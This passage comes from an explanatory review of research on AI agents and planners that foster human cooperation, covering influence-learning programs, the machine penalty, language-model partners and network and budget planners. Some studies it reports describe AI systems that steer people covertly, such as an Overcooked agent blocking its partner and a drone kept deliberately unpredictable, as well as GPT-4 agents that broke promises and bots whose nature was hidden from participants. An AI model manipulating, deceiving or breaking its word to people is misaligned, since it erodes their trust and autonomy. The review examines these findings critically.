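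A shared score can also be misleading, even when nobody's preferences change. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, had people catch moving targets with a computer partner. One of the five partners ignored what the person was doing. It had the highest individual score, and its teams also scored highest when targets were scarce. Yet people chose it over another partner only 20 per cent of the time when targets were scarce, and 23 per cent when they were plentiful. When targets were scarce, people chose a more considerate partner, whose teams scored nearly as well, in 65 per cent of its comparisons. People preferred partners whose scores were closer to their own, but their own score had no notable effect on their choice.

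A better objective would add up the participants' payoffs as they judge them, then subtract any harm to outsiders and the burden of interruptions. The system should also reject any plan that leaves someone worse off than if the system had done nothing. Without this rule, the outcome in which the generous player ends with 8 would still count as a success, because the total rose by 12.

### Programs that learn to influence people

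A designer could write down the effects of each action by hand, as in Omar's example, or let a program learn them from data. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) took the second approach in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, using a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two players cook and deliver soup. Their program learned from recordings of people playing together, without practising on anyone.

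In one test, a soup scored double if the program's human partner delivered it. Some of the recordings showed a player putting a plate down, and others showed a player picking up a nearby plate, but none showed a player deliberately passing a plate to the other. The program combined the two behaviours and learned to leave a plate close to its partner, who then dropped an onion and served the soup. Paired with ten human players, it scored higher than both the programs that imitated people and one that had practised with other programs.

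In a second test, soups made only of tomatoes earned double, and the program also estimated its partner's hidden strategy from their recent moves. It learned to stand between its partner and the onions until the partner went for tomatoes, then return to its own work. To find out whether the program's advantage with human partners came from influencing them, Hong and colleagues also paired the programs with a scripted partner that always chose onions. All the programs did about equally well with that partner, so the advantage probably came from changing what the human partners did.

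Ten players in a cooking game are a small sample, and the program had no way to tell them that tomatoes were worth more. An office system that blocked a colleague's access to a file when it could have explained its reason instead would rightly annoy people. Hong and colleagues warn that influencing people under the wrong objective can make them do worse, and they want such programs to account for their own uncertainty about what people value.

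Later work found that influence can wear off. Sagheb and colleagues had 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator meet an autonomous car 36 times. The car tried to slow drivers down, using a fixed model of how they respond. It succeeded at first, but drivers learned to ignore or avoid it.

Sagheb and colleagues then designed robots that expected people to adapt. One, a drone, repeatedly crossed paths with people carrying blocks across a room. It was rewarded for keeping them uncertain about its goal, so it switched at random between giving way early and giving way late. Over 25 encounters with each of 11 people, it had to back away less than a drone with a fixed model of people. But it kept its influence by being hard to understand, which makes it a poor example to follow in an office.

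Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, found an advantage in the opposite approach. They asked 300 people to guess which of two goals a program was heading for. People were right only 55 to 60 per cent of the time when the program hadn't been trained to reveal its goal, but did better when its training included a bonus for moves that revealed it.

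In another experiment, 400 people each played a coordination game with one of five programs. The program that modelled people's beliefs about its goal achieved the best joint results. In simulations, it succeeded 77 per cent of the time with partners who tried to infer its goal, compared with 66 per cent for the next best program. With simulated partners who ignored its goal, it succeeded 58 per cent of the time, while a program that modelled only behaviour succeeded 63 per cent. Modelling beliefs therefore helps only if people form such beliefs and act on them.

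The two approaches may differ because of their objectives. In Yu and colleagues' game, the program and the person earned the same reward, so the program did better when the person understood it. The drone's goal was to cross while people waited, but they wanted to cross first, so being unpredictable helped it. Concealment may help a system pursue a goal that Omar doesn't share, even if nobody designed it to deceive.

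### What to do about Omar

The probabilities here are invented, like those used to estimate Omar's view. Each is the chance that he contributes after a given action. The first two columns give that chance under each explanation of his refusals, and the other columns average the two, weighted by how likely each explanation is.

| Action | If he sees a conflict | If he doubts Ruth | Before the question | After "yes" | After "no" |
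|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10% | 40% | 19% | 29% | 13% |
| Explain the payoffs | 60% | 45% | 55% | 50% | 59% |
| Relay Ruth's true intention | 15% | 80% | 35% | 57% | 22% |

Before the question, the chance that Omar sees a conflict is 69 per cent, so explaining gives 0.69 × 60 + 0.31 × 45, or about 55 per cent. Explaining and relaying Ruth's intention are equally good when the chance that he sees a conflict is about 44 per cent. After a "yes", that chance falls to 36 per cent, so relaying her intention becomes the better choice.

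Asking helps less than this reversal suggests, because the system estimates only a 38 per cent chance of a "yes" and would explain the payoffs anyway after a "no". On average, asking first raises the chance that Omar contributes from 55 to 58 per cent. If the question annoyed him enough to lower that chance by three points, the system would do better not to ask.

Relaying is the best action for getting Omar to contribute, but it may still be bad for Ruth. If she works on the proposal whatever he does, and he has a 57 per cent chance of joining her, she gets 2.3 on average, less than the 3 she would get from her own work. Their combined payoff would average 5.8, compared with 6 if both did their own work.

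Ruth can avoid the loss by waiting for Omar's answer. The system could truthfully tell him that she will work on the proposal if he does. If this persuades him as often as an unconditional promise would, and he keeps his word, each of them averages about 3.6. Even if it persuades him less often, neither falls below 3.

If Omar still refuses, the system should reconsider its diagnosis. After hearing the message, people who only doubt their colleague would refuse 20 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for people who see a conflict. Assuming that the message didn't change his view, his refusal therefore raises the chance that he sees a conflict from 36 to 71 per cent, which makes explaining the payoffs the better choice. He may also just be busy, in which case neither message would help and the system should offer another afternoon.

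The best action also depends on whether Omar trusts the system. Suppose he suspects it works for his manager, and there is only an even chance that he believes what it tells him about Ruth. If a message he doesn't believe has no effect, relaying her intention gives a 43 per cent chance that he contributes. Explaining the payoffs still gives a 50 per cent chance if he can check the explanation himself, so the system should send him the funder's rules, under which incomplete proposals receive nothing.

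## Acting as a partner: reciprocity and the machine penalty

So far the system has tried to get Omar to cooperate by explaining the payoffs or telling him what Ruth intends to do. It could also do part of the work itself, and then people would respond to its actions as well as its messages. How they respond depends on the strategy it follows and on whether they feel they owe a machine anything.

### Generosity and copying

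The simplest strategy is to contribute every time. Like an unconditional commitment by Ruth, this gives Omar a reason to contribute in a Stag Hunt, but lets him gain by holding back in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Suppose a person and an AI partner share a series of tasks with the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, again with a 60 per cent chance of another task after each one. The table gives the person's average total payoff.

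| AI partner's strategy | Person always contributes | Person never contributes | Person alternates, holding back first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always contribute | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10.6 |
| Contribute first, then copy the person's last move | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Contribute until the person holds back, then never again | 7.5 | 6.5 | 5.6 |

With a partner that copies, a person does better by always contributing than by always refusing. But alternating between the two is slightly better still, because the partner goes back to contributing once the person does. Always contributing would be the best reply to copying only if the chance of another task were at least two-thirds. The unforgiving strategy removes the gain from alternating, but a partner using it would never cooperate with Omar again if he missed one afternoon because he was ill.

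Copying can also backfire in a Stag Hunt. If Omar stays out of the first task because he has doubts, a partner that copies him stays out of the second, which confirms his doubts. A partner that kept contributing would give him a reason to join.

### Copying in a group

*Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) compared generosity with copying in a simulated public goods game. The 1,024 players each had some probability of contributing and played in groups of five. Players who earned more had more descendants, and random mutations occasionally changed a player's probability of contributing. After thousands of generations, the players' behaviour showed which choice earned more.

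In a group of one player and *k* others, a player gets back *r*/(*k* + 1) for each unit they contribute, where *r* is the pot's multiplier. Without AI agents, contributing is worthwhile only if *r* is at least *k* + 1, which is 5 in a group of five. Hintze and Adami replaced a share *ρ* of each player's partners with AI agents and tried three policies.

Under the first policy, the agents always contributed. Total contributions rose, but the players were no more willing to contribute than before. Players receive a share of the agents' contributions whether or not they contribute themselves, so the agents' generosity doesn't change what a player gains or loses by contributing.

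The second policy let players decide how often the agents around them contributed. Players came to make the agents contribute while holding back themselves whenever *r* was below the threshold. Drivers who could program other people's cars to give way to them would be similarly tempted.

Only the third policy, in which agents copied the player, lowered the threshold. A player's unit now brings *ρk* more units from the agents that copy it, so contributing pays if

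*r* ≥ (*k* + 1) / (*ρk* + 1)

In a group of five without agents, a player gains by contributing only if the pot is multiplied by more than 5. That threshold falls to about 1.7 when agents that copy the player replace half of the player's partners, and to 1 when they replace all of them. In the four-person game described earlier, where the pot is multiplied by 1.6, each unit contributed returns 0.4 to the giver. One agent that copies the giver raises the return to 0.8, which is still a loss. Two raise it to 1.2, so the giver gains by contributing.

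No people took part, so the result concerns incentives, not how people feel about machines. The simulated agents also knew each player's inclination perfectly and copied it at once. Hintze and Adami acknowledge both simplifications. Each agent copied a single player, but an AI partner in a real group can contribute only one amount. If it matches the average of three colleagues, an extra unit from Omar brings only a third of a unit from the AI, and his return on that unit rises from 0.4 to about 0.53. Copying the average therefore does little to remove the temptation to hold back.

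An AI partner might instead try to keep conditional cooperators contributing by setting an example. Kulkarni and Brunswicker (2024), in *Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation*, trained a program to choose its own contributions so that three simulated conditional cooperators would contribute more. The simulated players repeated behaviour that had brought a satisfactory payoff and moved away from behaviour that hadn't, rather than calculating their best choice.

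A player started each round with one token, and a payoff of 1 counted as satisfactory. Suppose one player contributes the whole token, two others contribute half each, and the pot is multiplied by 1.6. If the program contributes nothing, the first player gets 0.8 and becomes less generous. If the program contributes its whole token, the first player gets 1.2 and becomes more generous. A timely contribution can therefore keep someone generous, even though that person would still earn more by contributing less.

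Over 25 rounds, groups with the trained program contributed 8 to 9 per cent more in total than groups of four simulated conditional cooperators. The gain is modest, especially since the simulated players responded exactly as they had in the program's training and had no information that one member of the group was a machine.

### The machine penalty

People often know when their partner is a machine, and this can change how they behave. The machine penalty is people's lower willingness to cooperate with a partner they believe is a machine. An experiment published by Ishowo-Oloko and others in 2019 separated the effect of this belief from the effect of the machine's behaviour. As Yasseri and colleagues describe it, participants played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a human or a bot, and the experimenters told them truthfully or falsely which it was. The bots were better than humans at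 getting people to cooperate, but this advantage disappeared when people learned that they were playing with a bot.

People can cooperate less with a machine even when they expect it to cooperate. According to *Playing Against the Machine*, Karpus and others found in 2021 that people playing a single round expected an AI partner to cooperate as much as a human would, but cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. A system that assures Omar it is reliable may therefore not change how he acts, because he may already expect it to contribute and feel no duty to return the favour.

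*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 162 studies comparing people paired with an artificial partner and people paired with a human, where both kinds of partner performed the task equally well. People were less generous to artificial partners, such as when dividing money in a dictator game, and showed less guilt and moral concern. But the review found no significant difference in strategic choices in economic games, or in how far people would rely on a partner when they had something to lose. The penalty seems to be largest when kindness is the only reason to cooperate, and smaller when cooperation also serves the person's own interests.

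A machine's assigned gender can also affect whether people cooperate with it. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, 2025), 402 people played a Prisoner's Dilemma with partners labelled as human or AI and given different genders. Mutzner and colleagues report that cooperation didn't differ significantly between human and AI partners, but Yasseri and colleagues report that the gender label did affect people's choices. If a designer gives an AI co-author a woman's name, people may therefore treat it as they habitually treat women.

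### Fair agents that sometimes broke their promises

Language models let researchers test whether a partner that people knew was an AI could overcome the penalty by talking. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, recruited 1,152 students in China. Each student played ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, with a new partner each round. Each player got 70 if both cooperated and 40 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player got 10 and the other got 80. Before choosing, each player sent two messages to the other.

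Some students played with each other and others with agents based on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The researchers gave each agent one of three personalities. Cooperative agents valued both players' payoffs, selfish agents valued only their own, and fair agents cared about fairness but somewhat prioritized their own interests. The table gives the results for the half of the students who knew whether their partners were humans or machines.

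| Partner | Pairs that agreed to cooperate | Agreements broken by the student | Agreements broken by the agent | Shortfall in students' cooperation compared with human pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 75.5% | 45.2% | n/a | n/a |
| Fair agent | 87.5% | 56.8% | 9.6% | 3.8 points |
| Cooperative agent | 81.1% | 68.2% | 0% | 16.9 points |
| Selfish agent | 79.7% | 79.2% | 71.7% | 26.5 points |

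The shortfall with fair agents was not statistically significant, so by this measure they overcame the penalty. But students still felt less obligation to machines, and broke their word to fair agents more often than to humans. The fair agents made up for this by reaching more agreements. Multiplying the figures in the table shows that students agreed to cooperate and then did so in about 41 per cent of games with humans, 38 per cent with fair agents and 26 per cent with cooperative agents.

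Wang and colleagues argue that fair agents succeeded partly because, like people, they were willing to withdraw cooperation. Human judges attributed most of the fair agents' broken promises to fear of being exploited or dislike of unequal payoffs. The students believed that other students cooperated most with fair agents, and that belief was the strongest predictor of their own cooperation. Some students expected others to return the cooperative agents' kindness, while some expected others to exploit it.

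The broken promises may not have increased cooperation. Holding back gained a student 10 points if the agent kept its promise and 30 if it didn't, so an unreliable partner gave students more reason to hold back. The personalities also differed in their messages and in how often they reached agreements, and nobody varied promise-breaking on its own. Wang and colleagues did not test an agent that is equally fair but makes only promises it will keep. A designer could try one that promises, for example, "I'll contribute if you do" and has a way to check whether the person contributed.

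Another weakness of the comparison is that the two groups of students differed. Those who knew they were playing with fair agents were in Xi'an and included more women, while those in the human pairs were in Kunming. These differences could explain some of the similarity between the two conditions. In the other half of the experiment, both groups were in Xi'an, and students knew only that a partner might be a human or a machine. Cooperation with fair agents was 2.2 points below the human level, again not a significant difference, which is somewhat reassuring. But it was also only 4.1 points higher than with cooperative agents, which was not significant either. The advantage of fairness over plain generosity is clearest when people know that their partner is a machine.

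### Talking to a partner one will meet again

*Playing Against the Machine* tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, with 234 people who met the same partner repeatedly. Each person played seven games, and each game had an 80 per cent chance of continuing after every round. People cooperated in 49 per cent of rounds when they couldn't talk to the AI and in 84 per cent when they could chat with it once before the game. Chatting before every round raised this only to 85 per cent.

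With chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with another person, though the difference was no longer statistically clear in the last three games. The experiment therefore found no machine penalty when people could talk, but it can't show that talking removed one, because it had no human pairs without chat. Earlier work suggests that talking can remove the penalty. In a 2018 study by Crandall and others, which the paper cites, even pre-programmed messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation between people and machines, to about the level of human pairs.

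Self-interest can explain much of this cooperation. Each player got 30 a round if both cooperated and 17 if neither did, while a player who exploited a cooperator got 37. The AI behaved most like a player who copies the other's last move. Against such a partner, someone who always cooperated would earn 150 on average over a game, and someone who never did would earn 105. So people had a good reason to cooperate even if they felt no obligation to a machine. The incentive was much the same without chat, so chat probably helped because people learned from it that the AI was willing to cooperate.

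They also seem to have used different strategies with human and AI partners. With another person, about 40 per cent copied their partner's last move, which was the most common strategy. With the AI, almost nobody did this, and about 40 per cent cooperated unconditionally, compared with 15 per cent with a human. Because nearly everyone cooperated, these strategies can't be cleanly separated in the data. When cooperation did break down, the person was almost always the first to defect, and the AI then punished for longer than people did. An AI partner that works with Omar every week should probably forgive faster than this one did.

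Experience with a machine may increase people's trust in it. In *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?*, Tan, Li and Wu (2025) had people play repeated trust games, in which one player hands over money and depends on the other to return some. People showed no initial preference for humans or AI, but came to trust AI more over the rounds and were more tolerant when it failed to cooperate.

Repetition alone can't be the whole explanation, because the 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and others was also repeated, and the bots still lost their advantage when people knew they were playing with bots. Nor can conversation alone, because Wang and colleagues' cooperative agents talked fluently and kept every promise, yet people often exploited them. Repetition and conversation seem to work better together than either does alone. Through conversation, people learn what the partner will do, and the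 prospect of further rounds gives them a reason not to exploit it. But the experiments also used different machines, payoffs and participants, so this is an inference from separate studies.

### One machine among three people

Working in a group changes who loses when a person holds back. In the experiment by Mutzner and colleagues, three people and a program played ten rounds of a public goods game. Each player had 100 tokens a round, and the experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5. Some groups thought the program was a fourth person and others knew it was an AI. After each round, players saw only the group's total.

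The label made almost no difference. Average contributions in AI-labelled groups were 0.4 tokens lower, and an equivalence test ruled out a difference of more than 5 tokens in either direction. Whatever the label, people contributed more when the others had contributed more in the previous round. Cooperation rates in a Prisoner's Dilemma afterwards were also about the same across labels. The researchers added the equivalence test after planning the study, but the estimate is precise enough that a large penalty in these groups is unlikely.

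The program's strategy had no reliable effect either. Groups in which it gave everything contributed only slightly more than those in which it gave nothing. Participants couldn't tell which member had given what, so they responded to the group rather than to the program. This weakens the case for leading by example. If Ruth and Omar see only that the proposal is progressing, they may never notice that the AI is doing its share.

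Who receives the money may partly explain this result. Of the 1.5 tokens produced by each token contributed, 0.375 went back to the giver, 0.75 to the two other people and 0.375 to the program, so anyone who held back to exploit the machine mostly hurt the other people. Mutzner and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Makovi and others (2025), who did find a machine penalty when participants believed that all their partners were machines. In that experiment, letting players punish each other raised cooperation with supposed machines but did not close the gap, whereas combining punishments with rewards closed it.

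However, trust can fall even when other people stand to lose. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes research by the economist Fabian Dvorak and others with more than 3,000 people. In five two-player games, an algorithm made choices that affected other people's real earnings, and people showed less trust when they knew it was involved. In a pair, people can easily tell whose choice the algorithm has replaced, while in Mutzner and colleagues' groups nobody could single it out. If Omar sends an AI to do his share, Ruth may respond less generously even though Omar will receive whatever she gives.

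### Whom people choose as a partner

Outside experiments, people can often leave a partner they dislike. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) tested what makes them stay. In this research, a competent partner achieves its aims effectively, and a warm one has aims that fit with the other person's. People played a game with trained agents in which their interests partly conflicted. Their ratings of both qualities helped predict which agents they preferred, even after accounting for the scores. According to Yasseri and colleagues, the ratings also helped predict whether people would keep playing with an agent. Similarly, in the target-catching game described earlier, people often preferred a considerate partner to the one with the highest score.

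An AI partner can also be so generous that it confuses people about each other. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) studied this with 675 people in *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*. In each round, a "selector" with 10 points could keep them or give them to one of two candidates. The chosen candidate received triple that, 30 points, and could return any number of them. Selectors could first ask each candidate a question, and they met a new pair every round.

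In the first study, some candidates were bots based on GPT-4o, but nobody told the participants. The bots returned 19.1 points on average, and the human candidates returned 11.4. The bots' messages were also more than twice as long, so selectors could have learned to recognise them, but they didn't. They chose humans and bots about equally often, and missed the better option in 43 per cent of rounds, compared with 32 per cent in groups without bots.

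Selectors had credited humans with the bots' generous returns. Their estimates of how much human candidates would return were about right at first, but by the last round they expected 13.7 points when humans actually returned 9.7, slightly less than the 10 points a selector could have kept. The human candidates were no more generous than those in groups without bots. Similarly, if an AI co-author finishes Omar's sections without telling Ruth, she may conclude that Omar is reliable and depend on him for the next proposal, when the AI isn't there.

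The second study compared undisclosed bots with labelled ones. With labels, selectors who invested chose the human 59 per cent of the time in the first two rounds, which shows a machine penalty. In the last five rounds they chose the human only 42 per cent of the time, as they learned that the bots returned more. Labels also cut the average amount selectors lost through poor choices from 3.9 to 2.7 points a round. People still overestimated the humans, but underestimated the bots by less than without labels.

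*Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a longer account, covering three experiments with 975 people. The preference in its title is good for people choosing a partner, but it complicates the job of a system meant to help people cooperate with each other. If Ruth learns that the AI always does its share, she may stop asking Omar, and the two colleagues may end up working apart even though the AI has been a good partner.

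### Which strategy to use

The designer should first work out which game people are in. For Ruth and Omar's proposal, which is a Stag Hunt, the AI partner should commit to a definite share of the work and do it even if one of them hesitates. This lowers the risk for whoever joins first. The share should be small enough that Ruth and Omar both still have to contribute, and the document should show who did what, so that neither gets credit for the AI's work.

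In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a person, an AI partner should contribute first, then match what the person does, and resume contributing soon after they do. It should explain this rule once, before work begins, because one conversation worked nearly as well as many. If the person exploits its forgiveness by alternating between contributing and not contributing, it can wait for two contributions in a row before it resumes. The designer has fewer options when the agent will meet a person only once. If people know the agent is a machine, a fair agent is a better choice than an unconditionally generous one, but it should offer a conditional commitment instead of a promise it might break.

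In larger groups, one more generous member has little effect, particularly if people see only a total. The AI could instead match each person's contribution separately and visibly. In the four-person game with a multiplier of 1.6, a person would get back what they gave only if the AI added at least 1.5 units for each unit of theirs. That may be practical when the AI can do the work easily, for instance if it formats and checks three pages for every two that Omar writes. If it isn't, changing how the group shares its gains is likely to achieve more than the AI can by contributing as a member.

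All of these strategies assume that people know which partner is the machine. Hiding this raised cooperation in the 2019 experiment, but whether to hide it is also an ethical question, and the later results weaken the practical case for it. People misjudged one another and chose worse partners when bots were undisclosed, whereas those who knew about the bots were wary at first and then learned from experience. A designer who expects a machine penalty in the first week should therefore plan a longer trial before replacing the AI partner or giving it a human name.

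## Changing who works with whom and how gains are shared

A planner changes the conditions under which others work, but does none of the work itself. Suppose the proposal really were the Prisoner's Dilemma that Omar imagined, and a system recorded who wrote each page. Whenever only one colleague contributes, the system moves credit worth 2.5 to that person from the one who stayed away, so each ends with 2.5 instead of 0 and 5. Omar now does better by contributing, whatever Ruth does. If she contributes, he gets 3 for joining her and 2.5 for staying away. If she doesn't, he gets 2.5 for contributing and 1 for staying away.

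By the measures used earlier, the transfer raises the correlation between the two payoffs from −0.69 to +1, which removes the conflict. Mutual dependence falls from 0.85 to 0.56 because more of Omar's payoff now depends on his own choice. An explanation couldn't have removed the conflict, since Omar would have been right about the payoffs. But the planner needs accurate records, because the same transfer would penalise him unfairly if he was ill that afternoon.

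### Helping people leave

A planner can also change who meets whom without changing the payoffs of each encounter. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, placed people in networks of 16, with an average of four or five human neighbours each. In each of 30 rounds, a person either paid 5 cents per neighbour to give each of them 10 cents, or paid nothing. Someone with five contributing neighbours earned 25 cents by contributing and 50 by holding back. If three of those neighbours then cut their ties with someone who held back, holding back again would earn that person only 20 cents a round.

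In every round, a random 5 per cent of pairs had a chance to make or break a tie. In some groups, each person also had a bot as a neighbour. The bots always contributed, and they offered people extra, optional chances to change their ties to other people. The versions of the bot differed only in which chances they offered.

| What the bots offered | People contributing at the start | People contributing at the end |
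|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Random changes | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| New ties to contributors | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Cutting ties to people who held back | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Introducing people to contributors did no good, though it sounds kinder than helping them drop those who hold back. People were more likely to contribute when more of their neighbours did, and less likely when they had more neighbours overall. The introductions let people who held back attach themselves to contributors, who then had less cooperative neighbours. Offers to cut ties left contributors with more cooperative neighbours, and they gradually came to earn more than the others. Bots that contributed or copied their neighbour, but didn't offer to change who was connected to whom, did not stop the decline in cooperation.

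Each version was tested on only eight groups, and the most successful version started lowest, so chance may explain part of its rise. But the final difference, 79.4 versus 36.4 per cent, is too large to dismiss as chance. The method also worked when people knew which neighbours were bots and which offers came from them, so designers don't need to hide the bots.

Shirado and Christakis then tried a single bot with five ties in each group of 16. The bot moved away from people who held back and formed ties with contributors. If a contributor it was tied to had a neighbour who held back, it suggested cutting that tie. It suggested a new tie only when all of that contributor's neighbours contributed. Cooperation again ended well above the level in groups without bots. More than half of the bot's later suggestions were introductions, which had failed when bots made them from the start. Introductions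 seem to help once contributors have some protection from people who hold back.

### Keeping defectors connected

Those bots followed rules that people wrote. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) instead had a program, the planner, learn its own rules through reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and gradually favouring those that bring a higher score. This takes far more practice than human groups can provide, so the planner practised for up to 50 million rounds on simulated players that the researchers had fitted to earlier human choices. Its score combined the players' earnings with a measure of the quality of its recommendations.

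The researchers then tested the planner on 208 people in 13 groups of 16, with the same costs and benefits as in the 2020 experiment. After each of 15 rounds, the planner saw the whole network and everyone's last choice and recommended ties to make or break. People could accept or refuse. Across conditions, about 70 per cent contributed at first. By the last round, 77.7 per cent did so with the planner, compared with 42.8 per cent in networks that never changed, 57.0 per cent with random recommendations and 61.2 per cent with a rule that separated contributors from non-contributors.

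The planner nearly always recommended ties between contributors and recommended cutting ties between defectors. Early in the game, it often recommended new ties between defectors and contributors. Later it recommended fewer of these and recommended cutting more of the existing ones. Defectors ended up at the edge of the network, each with a few neighbours, nearly all of them contributors.

Introductions failed in the earlier case, but this planner combined them with other changes. It removed ties between defectors, built up a well-connected core of contributors and protected that core more over time. Connections alone weren't enough to sustain cooperation, which declined when McKee and colleagues tested a planner that produced similar numbers of ties without regard to anyone's choices. It fell even faster with a planner that connected people as much as possible.

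On average, defectors in the planner's groups never earned less than contributors, so making defection unprofitable does not explain the planner's success either. McKee and colleagues suggest that fairness and conformity may explain why people contributed anyway. If so, when Omar seems unlikely to contribute, a planner might do better to place him with two reliable colleagues than to leave him among other doubters, even if he could take advantage of them at first. But those colleagues would bear the risk, so they should be able to refuse.

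### A common pool

Many groups can't choose their members but must share a budget. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), Koster, Pîslar and colleagues studied how a planner might divide such a budget. Four players shared a pool of 200 units. In each round, the planner gave some of it to each player, who decided how much to return and kept the rest. Returned units grew by 40 per cent, but the pool could never exceed 200 and couldn't recover once it reached zero.

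If the planner hands out the whole pool equally, each player gets 50. The group has to return about 143 units to refill the pool, which leaves each player about 14 to keep each round. If one player keeps all 50 while the others return their usual 36, the pool falls to 150, and under equal shares everyone gets 37.5 next time. The selfish player gains 36 now and loses 12.5 from the next share, while the other three each lose 12.5 and gain nothing.

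The researchers recorded several hundred games in which people played under simple rules, ranging from equal shares to shares in proportion to what each player had last returned. They trained neural networks to imitate these players, then trained a planner on the imitations, scoring it by the players' total takings. They tested the planner and three simple rules on 640 new people, with 40 groups playing under each. The Gini coefficient in the table measures inequality in total takings, from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one person has everything.

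| How the planner divided the pool | Games that lasted all 40 rounds | Games that ended with all four players active | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 5% | 5% | About 0.1 |
| Half equally, half in proportion | 30% | 30% | About 0.1 |
| In proportion to last returns | 60% | None | Just under 0.4 |
| Learned policy | 65% | About 36% | Just over 0.2 |

Equal shares encouraged free riding, and the pool collapsed. Under proportional shares, a player who returned nothing once received nothing afterwards and so could never return anything again. Often only one player was left to sustain the pool. With the learned policy, players took home about 150 per cent more than under proportional shares, the best of the simple rules. The policy's advantage in keeping everyone involved was much smaller, at about six percentage points over the half-and-half rule.

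The learned policy was generous and fairly equal when the pool was full, but favoured players who returned more when it was low. If a player returned nothing, it typically cut them off for one to five rounds, then made a generous offer to bring them back. The effect lasted as players gained experience. In a later experiment, groups played three games in a row with a retrained planner, and their earnings rose from the first game to the third, while those of groups under proportional shares fell.

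### Turning a program into a rule

A neural network that divides a budget can't easily explain itself, so Koster and colleagues looked for a formula that behaved like theirs. If the pool holds *R* units, the formula divides a fraction (*R*/200)²² equally and the rest in proportion to the last returns. The large exponent means that equal sharing begins only when the pool is nearly full. A player who returned nothing last time would receive:

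| Units in the pool | Fraction divided equally | Share of a player who returned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 50 |
| 190 | 32% | 15 |
| 180 | 10% | 4 |
| 150 | 0.2% | Less than 0.1 |

The formula is hard to exploit. A player who keeps everything while the others return 36 each brings the pool down to 150 and gets almost nothing next time. That player can keep free riding only if each of the other three returns about 48 of their 50 units. But an excluded player also depends on the others' restraint, and stays out if they return only enough to keep the pool at 150.

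With human players, the formula produced similar takings to the learned policy, with less inequality. A retrained planner later produced somewhat higher takings than the formula but again divided them less equally. Players rated the formula as fairer and easier to understand, and preferred to play with it again, though this may be partly because they had received an explanation of it. McKee and colleagues had a similar result with 224 people. When they replaced their network planner with a simple table of probabilities, based on the round and on what each pair had just done, cooperation rose about as much as it had with the original. The table recommended cutting a tie between a contributor and a defector 4.8 per cent of the time in the first round and 72.2 per cent in the last.

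A rule that suits one shared pool may not suit an organisation with many overlapping budgets. Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, simulated networks of 50 players, each at the centre of a pool shared with their neighbours. Players who ran too low on resources couldn't contribute. Equal shares led to almost no cooperation. Proportional shares kept about half the players cooperating but made them very unequal, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. In networks with a few highly connected players, a trained planner brought cooperation close to 100 per cent, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3.

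Oin and colleagues then approximated the planner with a mixture of three rules: share equally, share by contribution, or leave resources with the person at the centre of the pool. The best mixture depended on local wealth and how many connections the central person had. It sometimes left people with few connections more of their own pool so they could keep contributing. For people with a middling number of connections, it mostly divided the pool by contribution. For the best-connected people, it divided the pool more equally when local wealth was high.

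This readable version held up better on new networks and over much longer periods than the program it came from, whose results got worse on two of the four types of network. A simpler version that ignored connections did well only on networks where everyone had the same number of them. The two projects' rules respond to scarcity in opposite ways. Koster's formula stops giving equal shares when the pool is low, so that the pool can refill. Oin's mixture shares somewhat more equally when local resources are low, because people with nothing can't contribute. Before copying either rule, a manager has to find out whether the greater danger is a depleted pool or people left with nothing to contribute.

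### How many bots to add

*On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) found, in a mathematical model, that adding bots helps a group only up to a point. People in the model play a Prisoner's Dilemma with each neighbour and tend to copy neighbours who earn more. Bots occupy random positions in the network and never change their behaviour.

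Let *k* be the number of neighbours, *c* the cost of contributing to each and *b* the benefit to each. Let *Δ* be the strength of the bots' influence, meaning how much more a person gets from a bot by contributing than by holding back. For these payoffs, contributing becomes more common than holding back in the long run when the share of positions held by bots exceeds

(*kc* − *b*) / ((*k* − 1)(*Δ* + *c*))

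With four neighbours, and the network experiments' cost of 5 cents and benefit of 10 cents, bots that treat everyone alike must hold more than two-thirds of the positions. If the bots give contributors 5 cents more than others, a third is enough. If they give contributors 10 cents more, the threshold falls to 22 per cent. Even bots that do nothing help a little, because they separate contributors from people who would exploit them.

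Past a certain point, adding bots does harm because they separate people who might otherwise have copied each other's cooperation. In the 5-cent case, the model's equations put the best share of bots at about 60 per cent, although Fu and colleagues found the equations less accurate once bots outnumber people. Few offices would want that many bots, but a smaller share can also help. The single bot in the 2020 experiment held one position in 17 and still helped, presumably because it could change people's ties, whereas the bots in this model only change payoffs. The model has not been checked against human groups, so it is a reason for designers to add bots gradually and watch for a decline in cooperation, rather than aim for a particular share.

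### Incentives that can be withdrawn

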